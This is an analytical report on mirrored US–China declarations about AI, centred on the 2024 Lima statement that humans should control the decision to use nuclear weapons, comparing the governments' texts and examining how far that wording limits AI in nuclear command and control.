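# Mirrored US–China declarations on AI as reciprocal commitments

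## What a mirrored declaration is

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, alongside a Pacific economic summit. Each government then published its own account, and both contain almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". In the Chinese account, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reprints next to the American one, they "stressed" that need. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the leaders had agreed on the point and that the two countries were making this statement for the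 first time.

The two governments made further statements on artificial intelligence (AI) after Donald Trump succeeded Biden. By the end of September 2026 they had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, again in two separate documents.

The wording of the Lima sentence does little to clarify what each side has promised, or to whom. It records that the two presidents saw a need, but it contains no undertaking by either country to the other and has no addressee. It can be read as a pledge between the two presidents, as an assurance to everyone whom a nuclear war would harm, or as a shared opinion that obliges nobody.

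### Readouts and matching sentences

A mirrored declaration is a pair of statements in which two governments, publishing separately and at about the same time, take the same position in similar words. Most of the US–China examples on AI appear in readouts, which are accounts of a meeting that one government publishes and the other does not sign. Both governments use the term, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs titled its release about an earlier summit *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023). Usually, the leaders agree in conversation and each government then writes down the agreement, which is consistent with Sullivan's remark in Lima that the agreement would "be reflected in the readout."

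A mirrored declaration exists only where both governments published a sentence on the same point with both leaders as its subject. Only a few sentences in a readout have both leaders as their subject, and most report what one leader told the other. In the American account of the Lima meeting, Biden condemned North Korea's deployment of troops to Russia and raised concerns about Chinese trade policy. In the Chinese account, Xi set out seven lessons from the previous four years.

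Even then the match can be partial. Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, a year before Lima (Chinese texts refer to San Francisco). The two sides issued separate statements then too, according to *Reassurance, but no breakthrough. The Sino-US summit in San Francisco* (2023), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. One sentence on climate is identical in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), but the accounts differ on AI. In the American text, the leaders affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments. The Chinese text lists government talks on AI among areas for dialogue and cooperation, and that passage does not mention risk. The Carnegie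 Endowment (2023), an American think tank, judged the Chinese statement the vaguer of the two. The Woodside texts therefore mirror each other on holding AI talks but not on the purpose of those talks. This difference is hard to attribute to translation, since the two sides were evidently able to match their wording on climate.

Two accounts of one meeting may also share almost nothing, so separate publication on nearly the same day is not enough for a mirrored declaration. The talks that the leaders had agreed on at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) records that American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), reports that the Chinese delegation objected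 to American restrictions on China's AI sector. Only the Chinese account mentions that both sides recognized opportunities as well as risks in AI.

### Other ways of putting an agreement on record

A treaty, such as the United Nations Charter, is a written agreement that states conclude under international law, and a party that breaks it commits a legal wrong. In the Chinese readout of the Woodside summit, Biden mentions that the United States and China signed the Charter in San Francisco. In both governments' accounts of the Woodside and Lima summits, the leaders stress upholding it. The Charter would bind both states even if it appeared in neither government's readouts.

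In a joint statement, governments agree on a single text and issue it together. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in January 2022, in a text the White House published as *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). In it, the five governments write as "we" and affirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Each government answers for every word, and none has its own version. Governments sign some joint statements and only release others, but a signature alone does not determine whether a statement is legally binding.

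A unilateral pledge is a government's statement about its own future conduct, with no matching statement from anyone else. In the Chinese readout of the Woodside meeting, Xi pledged that China "will not take the old path of colonization and plundering". He then asked the United States not to suppress China, but he did not make the pledge depend on its answer.

States can also back the same resolution at the United Nations. Both Lima readouts record that China and the United States had co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI. A resolution, like a joint statement, is a common text. But a co-sponsor supports a recommendation to all states, and does not by doing so promise anything in particular to the government that drafted it.

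One side's report of what the other agreed to is the form most easily mistaken for a mirrored declaration. In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of AI. (The Trump administration officially uses the term for AI in general, not for a system beyond human ability.) China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry as replying that it "respects the US side's wording", which falls short of agreeing to use the term.

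Beijing reports American positions the same way. According to the Chinese readout of the Woodside meeting, Biden reaffirmed "five commitments", including that the United States does not seek to change China's system and does not support Taiwan's independence. The American readout contains no such list. Someone who read only one readout would misjudge what both governments had been willing to publish.

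### Three senses of "commitment"

Officials and commentators use "commitment" to mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement over the value of the Lima sentence comes from switching between these meanings.

A legal commitment is a duty under international law. If the Lima sentence were a legal commitment and the United States later gave software the authority to launch nuclear weapons, China could call this unlawful and demand that it stop. The strategic situation might be the same, but the complaint would have a recognized basis, and US government lawyers would have had to consider it beforehand.

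A political commitment is a promise between states that carries no legal obligation but has diplomatic consequences if broken. Xi described those consequences in Lima, where, according to the Chinese readout, he told Biden that if the American side always says one thing and does another, it will damage its own image and undermine trust between the two countries. The agreement at Woodside to hold talks on AI is a fair example of a political commitment that both sides kept. They had no legal obligation to meet, but six months later they met in Geneva, where, in the Chinese account, both reaffirmed their "continued commitment" to carrying out what the presidents had agreed. This is limited evidence for the nuclear sentence, because a meeting is easy to hold and to observe, whereas checking that a human being really controls a launch decision would require knowledge of another state's most secret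 systems.

In the study of strategy, a commitment is a move that changes what will later be in a state's interest. Suppose that breaking a promise would bring a government a benefit worth 10 and a loss of trust worth 3. A government that follows its interest will break the promise, however solemn it was. It has committed itself in the strategic sense only if it does something now that raises the loss above 10 or reduces the benefit below 3. It might dismantle the equipment it would need for the breach, or admit inspectors who would detect the breach early. A public statement can have the same effect if voters, allies or the rival would punish the leader for going back on it. Whether they would is a question of fact that can't be settled from the statement's wording.

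One of the three senses can apply without the others. A state can have a legal duty even when it has every incentive to break it and nobody can check whether it complies. A state can also constrain itself without promising anything, by building its forces so that a human must act before any launch.

### Matched, reciprocal and conditional

The readouts also leave open how the two sides' positions relate to each other. For example, their positions on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons are matched if both governments say they favour keeping it. They are reciprocal if each government keeps human control because the other does. An obligation to keep it is conditional if a government must do so only if the other does, or only if some stated event occurs. The texts can show that positions match, but reciprocity depends on why each government acts, and a commitment can be conditional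 only if it is an obligation.

Suppose China learned that the United States had handed some launch decisions to software. If the two positions merely matched, China's declaration would still stand, since it contains nothing about what happens if the United States acts otherwise. If China had been keeping human control only because the United States did, it would have lost its reason and might well stop, despite its declaration. Under a conditional obligation, the agreement would allow China to stop. The two governments would then probably argue over whether the condition had occurred, so a workable conditional obligation needs an accepted way of finding out.

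The two governments' statements in a mirrored declaration match, but neither government's conduct necessarily depends on the other's. A government that keeps officers in charge of its missiles because it distrusts software would do so whatever its rival did, so its conduct would not be reciprocal even if both governments had published identical sentences. This is a real possibility with nuclear weapons, because a state whose own machine launches by mistake would suffer from the retaliation. An outsider therefore cannot tell from identical texts alone whether the governments' conduct is reciprocal.

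The outcomes of the September 2026 summit include another type of bargain. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an arrangement for a "reciprocal tariff reduction" of 30 billion dollars. The American version, summarized in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), provides better tariff treatment for goods of that value "in each direction". Each side gives something up and gets something comparable in return. On AI, the governments agree in both documents to hold a dialogue and establish a channel for incidents, but there is no such exchange. The channel could one day carry a conditional obligation to notify the other government within a set number of hours if an accident of a listed type happens. The published lines do not include a duty to notify or a definition of an incident.

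### The statements in order

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After the Beijing visit in May, a Chinese spokesman announced an agreement to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents keeping AI under human control as Xi's own view. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and described an agreement between the two leaders about military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

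| Date | Occasion and form | Who published what |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside summit; separate readouts | White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs: government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks between officials; separate accounts | White House (15 May) and CGTN (16 May): each side's views and complaints |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima meeting; separate readouts | White House and China's foreign ministry, both in Pekingnology: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
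| 19 May 2026 | After Trump's visit to Beijing; remarks at a press briefing | Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, in Xinhua: agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington; American fact sheet, Chinese list of outcomes | White House, quoted in The Korea Times, and Xinhua: dialogue and incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting; Chinese news-agency account, American television interview | Xinhua: Xi on human control of AI; Bessent on CNBC, in Rediff: humans in military decisions |

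## The Lima statement of November 2024 and its versions

The American government asked for something like the Lima sentence in June 2023, seventeen months before Xi agreed to it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023) proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which had issued the 2022 joint statement on nuclear war, take joint steps to reduce nuclear risk. He wanted to begin with advance notice of missile launches, a small measure that might build momentum for others, including keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. A process has a human in the loop if it cannot finish unless a person acts.

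Press coverage made the proposal sound more ambitious. According to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, the White House would seek a global accord that AI programs could never authorize the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop. By November 2024 the plan had narrowed from five governments to two, and the text covered only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence does not mention the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders, which are also part of command and control.

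In June 2023 even the smaller version looked unlikely. Sullivan complained that China disclosed neither the size of its nuclear forces nor its missile launches. He added that Beijing would not "compartmentalize", meaning it would not discuss nuclear stability separately from the two countries' other disputes.

### The Woodside and Geneva talks

At Woodside in November 2023, the leaders agreed to hold talks on AI but made no agreement linking AI with nuclear weapons. The White House readout lists arms control and non-proliferation among continuing consultations, well away from the sentence on AI.

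Two weeks after the summit, a reporter asked Wu Qian, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, about press reports that the two countries might agree to limit unsupervised military uses of AI. Wu neither confirmed nor denied a deal with Washington, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). He called on all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI, and said China wanted to work with all parties to ensure that the weapon systems concerned always remain under human control. This appears to go further than the Lima sentence because it is about weapon systems in general and contains the word "always". But Wu was describing an aim for an international consensus, and he did not mention nuclear weapons.

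According to the Chinese account, as translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Geneva talks of May 2024 with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) lists American delegates from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, and Chinese delegates from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side's list includes a defence ministry, so detailed bargaining over nuclear command was unlikely at Geneva.

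On the eve of the meeting, however, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, adds that a State Department official had that month asked China to match a 2022 US commitment to preserve human control over nuclear weapons. China announced a more general agenda, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed as the technological risks of AI, global governance and other matters of concern to either side. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of the day.

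Both sides published complaints after the meeting. The Chinese delegation also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, CGTN reported, which was awkward for an American government that wanted a bilateral promise. The meeting ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

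Later judgements of the Geneva meeting depend on what the observer had hoped for. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, conceded that it brought no significant results, but thought it important that it happened at all and said the two sides had identified areas of risk for further work. The Tsinghua University scholar Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, described it as a cautious but meaningful step that made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. "Standing item" seems generous for the period before Lima, because the two governments had held only one session and announced no date for a second when their presidents met in November.

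### How the two sides reached the sentence

Sullivan has given two figures for how long the negotiation lasted, neither with a starting date. He wrote "more than a year" in his essay and said "nearly a year" in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), a February 2026 interview. Woodside and Lima were a year and a day apart, so the longer figure would mean that the bargaining began before or at Woodside, which would fit the press reports that Wu Qian was asked about. The shorter figure would mean that it began soon after Woodside. Sullivan's remark to reporters in Lima, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", is compatible with both. He also placed the Geneva talks in the summer of 2024 in the PBS interview, so his dates there are probably approximate.

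Either figure is a long time to take over one sentence, particularly one that Sullivan himself called "relatively low hanging fruit". He gives two reasons for the delay in his essay. The first is that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so accepting it in a bilateral deal with the United States would make a disagreement between Beijing and Moscow public. On this account, China could have hesitated to endorse human control alongside Washington even if it had no objection to the principle.

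There is outside evidence that China was reluctant. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) mentions months of reported resistance before Lima, and China had declined to endorse a text on military AI in Seoul only two months earlier. The evidence for its reasons is weaker. Sullivan was the senior American official involved and regards the sentence as an achievement, which looks larger if the negotiation was hard. His point about Russia is plausible, but it is his interpretation of Chinese motives.

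Chinese officials do not appear to have published a comparable account of the bargaining. In their statements from the period, they seem to present the principle as never in dispute and American conduct as the problem. In the answer quoted above, Wu Qian also opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who said that China was open to cooperation while American "hegemony" undermined it. In Lima, Xi objected to American technology restrictions, as his delegation had in Geneva, and Sullivan told reporters that Biden had defended the restrictions.

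The two explanations overlap. The scepticism Sullivan described may be much the same as the Chinese complaint that the United States asked for cooperation on risk while trying to hold China back. The explanations differ on Russia, which the Chinese statements leave out, and on which side changed its position. In Sullivan's account, China eventually accepted an American proposal. A Chinese official could reply that his government had been calling for human control of weapons for at least a year and that the United States had finally joined it.

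### Three texts compared

Three official English texts record what the presidents agreed about AI. The White House published a readout, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours after posting its readout, the ministry added a statement by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the spokesperson introduced as further context.

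| Subject | White House readout | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, readout | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI talks | "candid and constructive dialogue" | "candid and constructive dialogue" | "candid and constructive dialogue" |
| Each other's UN resolutions on AI | co-sponsored | co-sponsored | co-sponsored |
| Risks of AI | "address the risks of AI systems" | nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems" |
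| Safety | "improve AI safety" | nothing | "make AI safer" |
| Cooperation | improve it | "enhance international cooperation" | "enhance international cooperation" |
| Benefits | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good and for all" |
| Verb for the nuclear sentence | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" |
| Nuclear sentence | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | the same words | the same words |
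| Military AI | leaders "stressed" the need to weigh risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | nothing | leaders "stressed" the need to weigh risks and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The overview follows the White House text almost clause by clause. The points come in the same order, and the leaders "affirmed" and "stressed" the same things. The small differences, such as "make AI safer" for "improve AI safety", are typical of separate translations of one text. This suggests the two governments agreed on common wording for the whole passage before the meeting, although neither has published it.

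The Chinese readout differs from the other versions, and one difference, the verb "stressed" in its English text, comes from translation. In the Chinese version, which Han and Yang filed from Lima for Xinhua, the state news agency, a single long sentence covers the AI dialogue, the UN resolutions, international cooperation and nuclear weapons. Its main verbs are 认为 ("hold" or "believe") and 确认 ("affirm"). The nuclear clause has no verb for "stressed" and begins with 应 ("should"). The usual Chinese word for "stress", 强调, occurs several times elsewhere in the same report, where Xi stresses his own points, so the drafters could easily have used it here. The English translators apparently broke up the long sentence and added "stressed" to its last part. The word is therefore not a sign that China meant something stronger or weaker than the United States.

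Unlike the English, the Chinese clause can also be read as saying that the two countries should maintain "the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", as if they had already made such a decision. The foreign ministry's English version, which matches the American one word for word, shows which reading China wanted foreigners to adopt. The difference matters little in practice because people stay in charge of nuclear use under either reading.

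The Chinese version of the readout, like the English one, has nothing on AI risks, AI safety or military AI, so translation does not explain the omissions. The Woodside readout also left out AI's risks. Beijing is unlikely to have objected to the passage on military AI, because the foreign ministry published it the same day and its key phrase was already standard in Chinese policy. The Chinese government's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), known in English as the Global AI Governance Initiative, had called on countries in October 2023 to be "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) with military AI, and Wu Qian repeated the phrase a month later. The readout may have omitted the passage to save space or to show Xi and Biden agreeing on AI's benefits, but the documents do not settle which.

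The shared phrase may also mean different things to the two governments. In *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a later submission to the United Nations on military AI, the Chinese government explains what being prudent and responsible involves: major powers should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority or to damage the reasonable security interests of others, and they should prevent an arms race. Sullivan, by contrast, wrote that in office he had worked hard to keep the American lead in AI, and that he expected the race for leadership in military uses to heat up. An American official could endorse "prudent and responsible" in Lima without accepting the Chinese interpretation. The nuclear sentence leaves less room for such a misunderstanding than any other wording on AI, because it names a particular decision and specifies who should control it.

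The published sentence does not mention AI, and only its place in a paragraph on AI shows that AI is the alternative to human control. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English report published the same morning, added the words "instead of AI". Sullivan's paraphrases have gone further. In his essay he called the Lima text a "joint statement", although the governments never issued one together. He told PBS that the two countries had agreed, as a matter of policy, to ensure that the decision "would never be handed over to an AI". The published sentence contains neither "ensure" nor "never", words that make Sullivan's version a promise about all future conduct. He may have been reporting what the negotiators understood one another to mean, but China has not published anything in those terms.

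### What none of the versions contains

No version defines human control. The term might cover both an officer who can stop a launch that a machine has prepared and a president who decides with no machine involved. The versions also contain no conditions, such as a promise by either government to keep humans in control for as long as the other does.

Sullivan had used the same wording about Russia in a June 2023 speech, when he said that the United States would respect the central limits of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, "as long as Russia does". He also announced that the United States had stopped sending Russia the daily notifications the treaty required, in response to Russian violations. New START gave each side specified benefits that the other could withhold, whereas the Lima texts provide no comparable benefits and set no consequence for a breach.

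The texts set no duration either. The only hint about time is the verb "maintain", which presupposes that humans already control the decision in both countries. Neither government therefore had to change anything to act consistently with the sentence on the day it appeared. This helps explain how two distrustful rivals could agree on it, but also limits what the agreement shows about their willingness to make concessions.

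The texts give neither side a way to check the other's compliance, such as inspections, data exchanges or technical briefings. In his essay, Sullivan acknowledges in general terms that algorithms and their capabilities are much harder to assess than missiles and warheads, which have signatures that outsiders can detect and count.

The Lima texts do not arrange a further meeting on AI or specify who would next discuss AI and nuclear weapons, or when. On this point Lima was less specific than Woodside. The Chinese texts express a general wish to keep up the momentum in communication, and in the American text the leaders affirm the need to continue military contacts.

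### What Sullivan told reporters in Lima

Sullivan acknowledged that the sentence settled little. According to the White House transcript, a reporter asked him how imminent the threat was and what the agreement would look like in practice. "You need to start somewhere", he replied, and human control over nuclear use was a straightforward principle to build on. He said he was not suggesting that anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and he did not believe the risk was imminent. He was concerned that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds" on anything in either field.

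If no government was about to automate its launch decisions, the sentence did not stop anyone from doing so. On Sullivan's own account, it was valuable mainly because agreeing on it showed that the two governments could negotiate on the subject. The agreement would therefore be worth little if later talks did not build on it.

When a reporter asked whether "nuclear risk reduction" referred to arms control, Sullivan distinguished the two. Arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He added that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps". He said responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards them, but China would decide for itself whether to do so. Asked whether Beijing's position had changed since it turned down the Seoul text, he told reporters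 to ask the Chinese.

The other uncertainty was whether the agreement on AI would outlast Biden's term, which had about two months left. A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement it. "No, obviously not", he answered. He said the incoming administration would make its own decisions, though he expected some of the Biden team's work to continue naturally. Before the talks began, Xi, who was staying in office, had said that China was ready to work with the new administration to maintain communication and expand cooperation (Biden and Xi, 2024, *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping*). He did not mention nuclear weapons in that offer.

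## What human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons rules out

The Lima sentence concerns one decision, but the leader who makes it relies on a long series of acts before and after it, and machines already carry out many of them. How far the sentence restricts AI depends on which of these acts count as part of "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

### The steps of a launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the military term for the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes American nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. It has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces to act on them. NC3 is the means of performing those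 functions, and includes people and procedures as well as equipment. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

A launch in response to an apparent attack can be broken into six steps. Satellites and radars detect something, and officers assess whether it is an attack. Advisers put options to the leader, who decides. Communications systems then transmit the order and crews execute it. If the leader means to launch before the enemy's warheads land, there may be only minutes for all six steps. In other situations, the leader may have days or weeks to decide.

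| Step | What AI might do | Lima sentence, read narrowly | Lima sentence, read broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out missile launches in satellite data | Allowed | Allowed if people can check what it finds |
| Warning assessment | Estimate how likely it is that an attack is under way | Allowed | Allowed if people make the final assessment |
| Options | Rank or remove courses of action | Allowed | Allowed if people control what the leader sees |
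| Decision | Choose to use nuclear weapons | Breach | Breach |
| Transmission | Encode and route the order | Allowed | Allowed if people can stop a false order |
| Execution | Launch when a valid order arrives | Allowed | Breach unless a person takes part |

On the narrow reading, the sentence covers only the fourth step. A human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and machines may do everything else. Software that launched missiles without an order would still be a breach, because it would in effect have made the decision.

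The broad reading rests on the words "control over". If a president orders a launch because of a false report of an attack, the president makes the decision, but the source of the report does more to determine the outcome. One could reasonably deny that the president controlled the decision. The broad reading therefore covers whatever shapes the decision, and arguably whatever carries it out. It still doesn't ban AI from those steps, since people can use AI and remain in charge of it.

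### Broader wording in national policies

The US government had already made a broader commitment when it negotiated the Lima sentence. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, it pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States used nearly the same words that year in a United Nations working paper, quoted by Shanahan, promising human "control and involvement" in those actions and calling this long-standing policy. The working paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies to any technology.

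"Informing" covers sensing, warning and the preparation of options, and "executing" covers transmission and launch. The formula still leaves room for interpretation, because each government decides which actions are "critical". It must cover a model used to inform the president whether an attack is real, but it probably doesn't cover one that schedules missile maintenance.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This gives human control of the execution step a basis in American law, whereas the posture review was only a policy document that a later administration could replace.

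The difference between the American formula and the Lima sentence is the best evidence for the narrow reading. The United States already used broader wording, yet the Lima sentence covers only "the decision to use". Two months before Lima, China had also declined to endorse the Seoul text, which contained a pledge to keep "human control and involvement" for all actions concerning nuclear weapons employment and was adopted by about 60 of the 100 countries present, according to GZERO Media (2024). China may have objected to something else in that text, which dealt with military AI in general, but the sequence suggests that narrower wording made agreement easier.

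The broad formula had already proved hard to spread. Shanahan notes that the State Department included it in the first draft of its declaration on responsible military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

China does not appear to have published a policy on AI in NC3 comparable to the American one, and its officials speak about military AI more generally. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of the Chinese delegation explained a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at a later summit in A Coruña, Spain.

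Chinese nuclear doctrine offers some indirect evidence. China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and a state that intends to wait until it has been attacked has less need for software that speeds up its decision. But the pledge may have limits. Michael Sheridan, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites an October 2024 US Defense Intelligence Agency report that says China's strategy probably includes considering a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces. In that situation Chinese leaders, too, might have to decide quickly.

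### American policy since 2025

The Trump administration has kept the broad formula. In a joint *Explanation of vote* at the United Nations in October 2025, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2025) repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The United States therefore still publicly commits itself to more than the Lima sentence requires.

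American officials have meanwhile stressed the advantages of AI. In testimony that Shanahan quotes, General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered four days before the joint explanation, predicts that AI will improve commanders' situational awareness and make international relations more stable.

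The two positions are compatible if "human control" means people supervise the machines. They become harder to reconcile in a crisis, because faster decisions leave less time for supervision.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles with high confidence, and a president with a few minutes left accepts the report and orders a launch. This satisfies the narrow reading because a human made the decision. But people tend to trust machines too much (automation bias), and Shanahan expects this to be especially dangerous when time is short and the evidence ambiguous. A system that does well in simulations may also fail in real operations, because there is little data for training or testing AI in NC3, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

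This case would be hard to call a breach without also condemning practices older than AI. Leaders who plan for launch on warning have always had to rely on sensors and computers they could not check in time. The verb "maintain" in the Lima sentence also implies that existing arrangements are the baseline, so a quick decision based on a machine's warning probably complies with the sentence, even if the president does little more than approve what the machine reports.

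An automatic retaliation system is a harder case. A leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack might switch on software that launches missiles if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. The government could argue that the leader made the decision in advance by switching the system on. But people switch on every machine, so if that were enough, even a fully automatic launch system would comply and the sentence would exclude nothing. A more sensible interpretation is that a person must decide about the actual situation, with the power to say no. On that interpretation, automatic retaliation is a breach once the system can fire without anyone having judged whether an attack has taken place.

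The government could reply that the leader retains control as long as someone can switch the system off. That is a fair point in peacetime, but the system is built for a moment when nobody may be left to switch it off. The broad American formula rules out such a system more clearly, because it requires human involvement in executing a launch.

Suppose the leader chooses freely among three options, but an AI model has removed a fourth, which was to wait for better information. The narrow reading clearly allows this, while under the broad reading it depends on whether a person reviewed what the model removed. Human advisers have always filtered options too, and a president who never hears of an alternative cannot choose it. But a president can ask an adviser why a plan is missing, and may not know that software helped prepare the list. For this reason, Shanahan wants American leaders to require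 explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content, has contributed to assessments behind nuclear options.

He also warns that some of the influence will come from outside NC3. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarize reports on Chinese troop movements, and the summary might later end up in a nuclear briefing. Neither the Lima sentence nor the American formula deals well with this case. The analyst's work may not have seemed "critical" to any nuclear decision at the time.

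The last case is delegation. If a leader authorizes a submarine commander to launch under certain conditions, and the commander relies on AI to tell whether those conditions have been met, a human still decides. The Lima sentence does not require that person to be the head of state. The American formula of 2022 refers to the president's decisions, so delegation is harder to reconcile with it. A commander cut off from the capital might have no source of information except the AI, and so could contribute less to the decision than the president in the first case, who could at least consult advisers. Even so, this would breach the published sentence only under a very demanding idea of control.

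### How the sentence grew in retelling

Several later accounts overstate the Lima sentence. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) states twice that the two leaders also agreed to "avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems", but neither government's text contains such a promise. Shanahan describes an agreement that AI must never supplant human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of launches, which adds execution and the word "never". The CEPA article describes an agreement that humans must keep "control over nuclear weapons", which is broader than control over the decision to use them.

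The version in Bucknall and colleagues' paper changes the most. It would forbid AI in early warning, communications and planning, which would put the United States in breach almost at once. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American strategy for connecting all the armed forces' command systems, in which AI analyses incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into this network. A Chinese official who had read only the stronger version could accuse Washington of breaking its commitment, and an American could truthfully answer that Washington had never made that commitment.

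The exaggeration also affects how scholars judge the prospects for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues cite Lima as an example of rivals acting together against a shared risk. Giving up AI throughout nuclear command would be a real sacrifice for both countries, but promising to leave the final decision to a person required them to give up much less. Lima is still an example of cooperation, but a smaller achievement than the exaggerated account suggests.

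### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

Mexico brought the broader question to the United Nations in 2025. The General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, quotes the Lima sentence and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It goes well beyond Lima. It demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems as a whole, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies declaring that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies. The resolution is not legally binding.

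The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although it quoted with approval the Lima sentence that the United States and China had produced.

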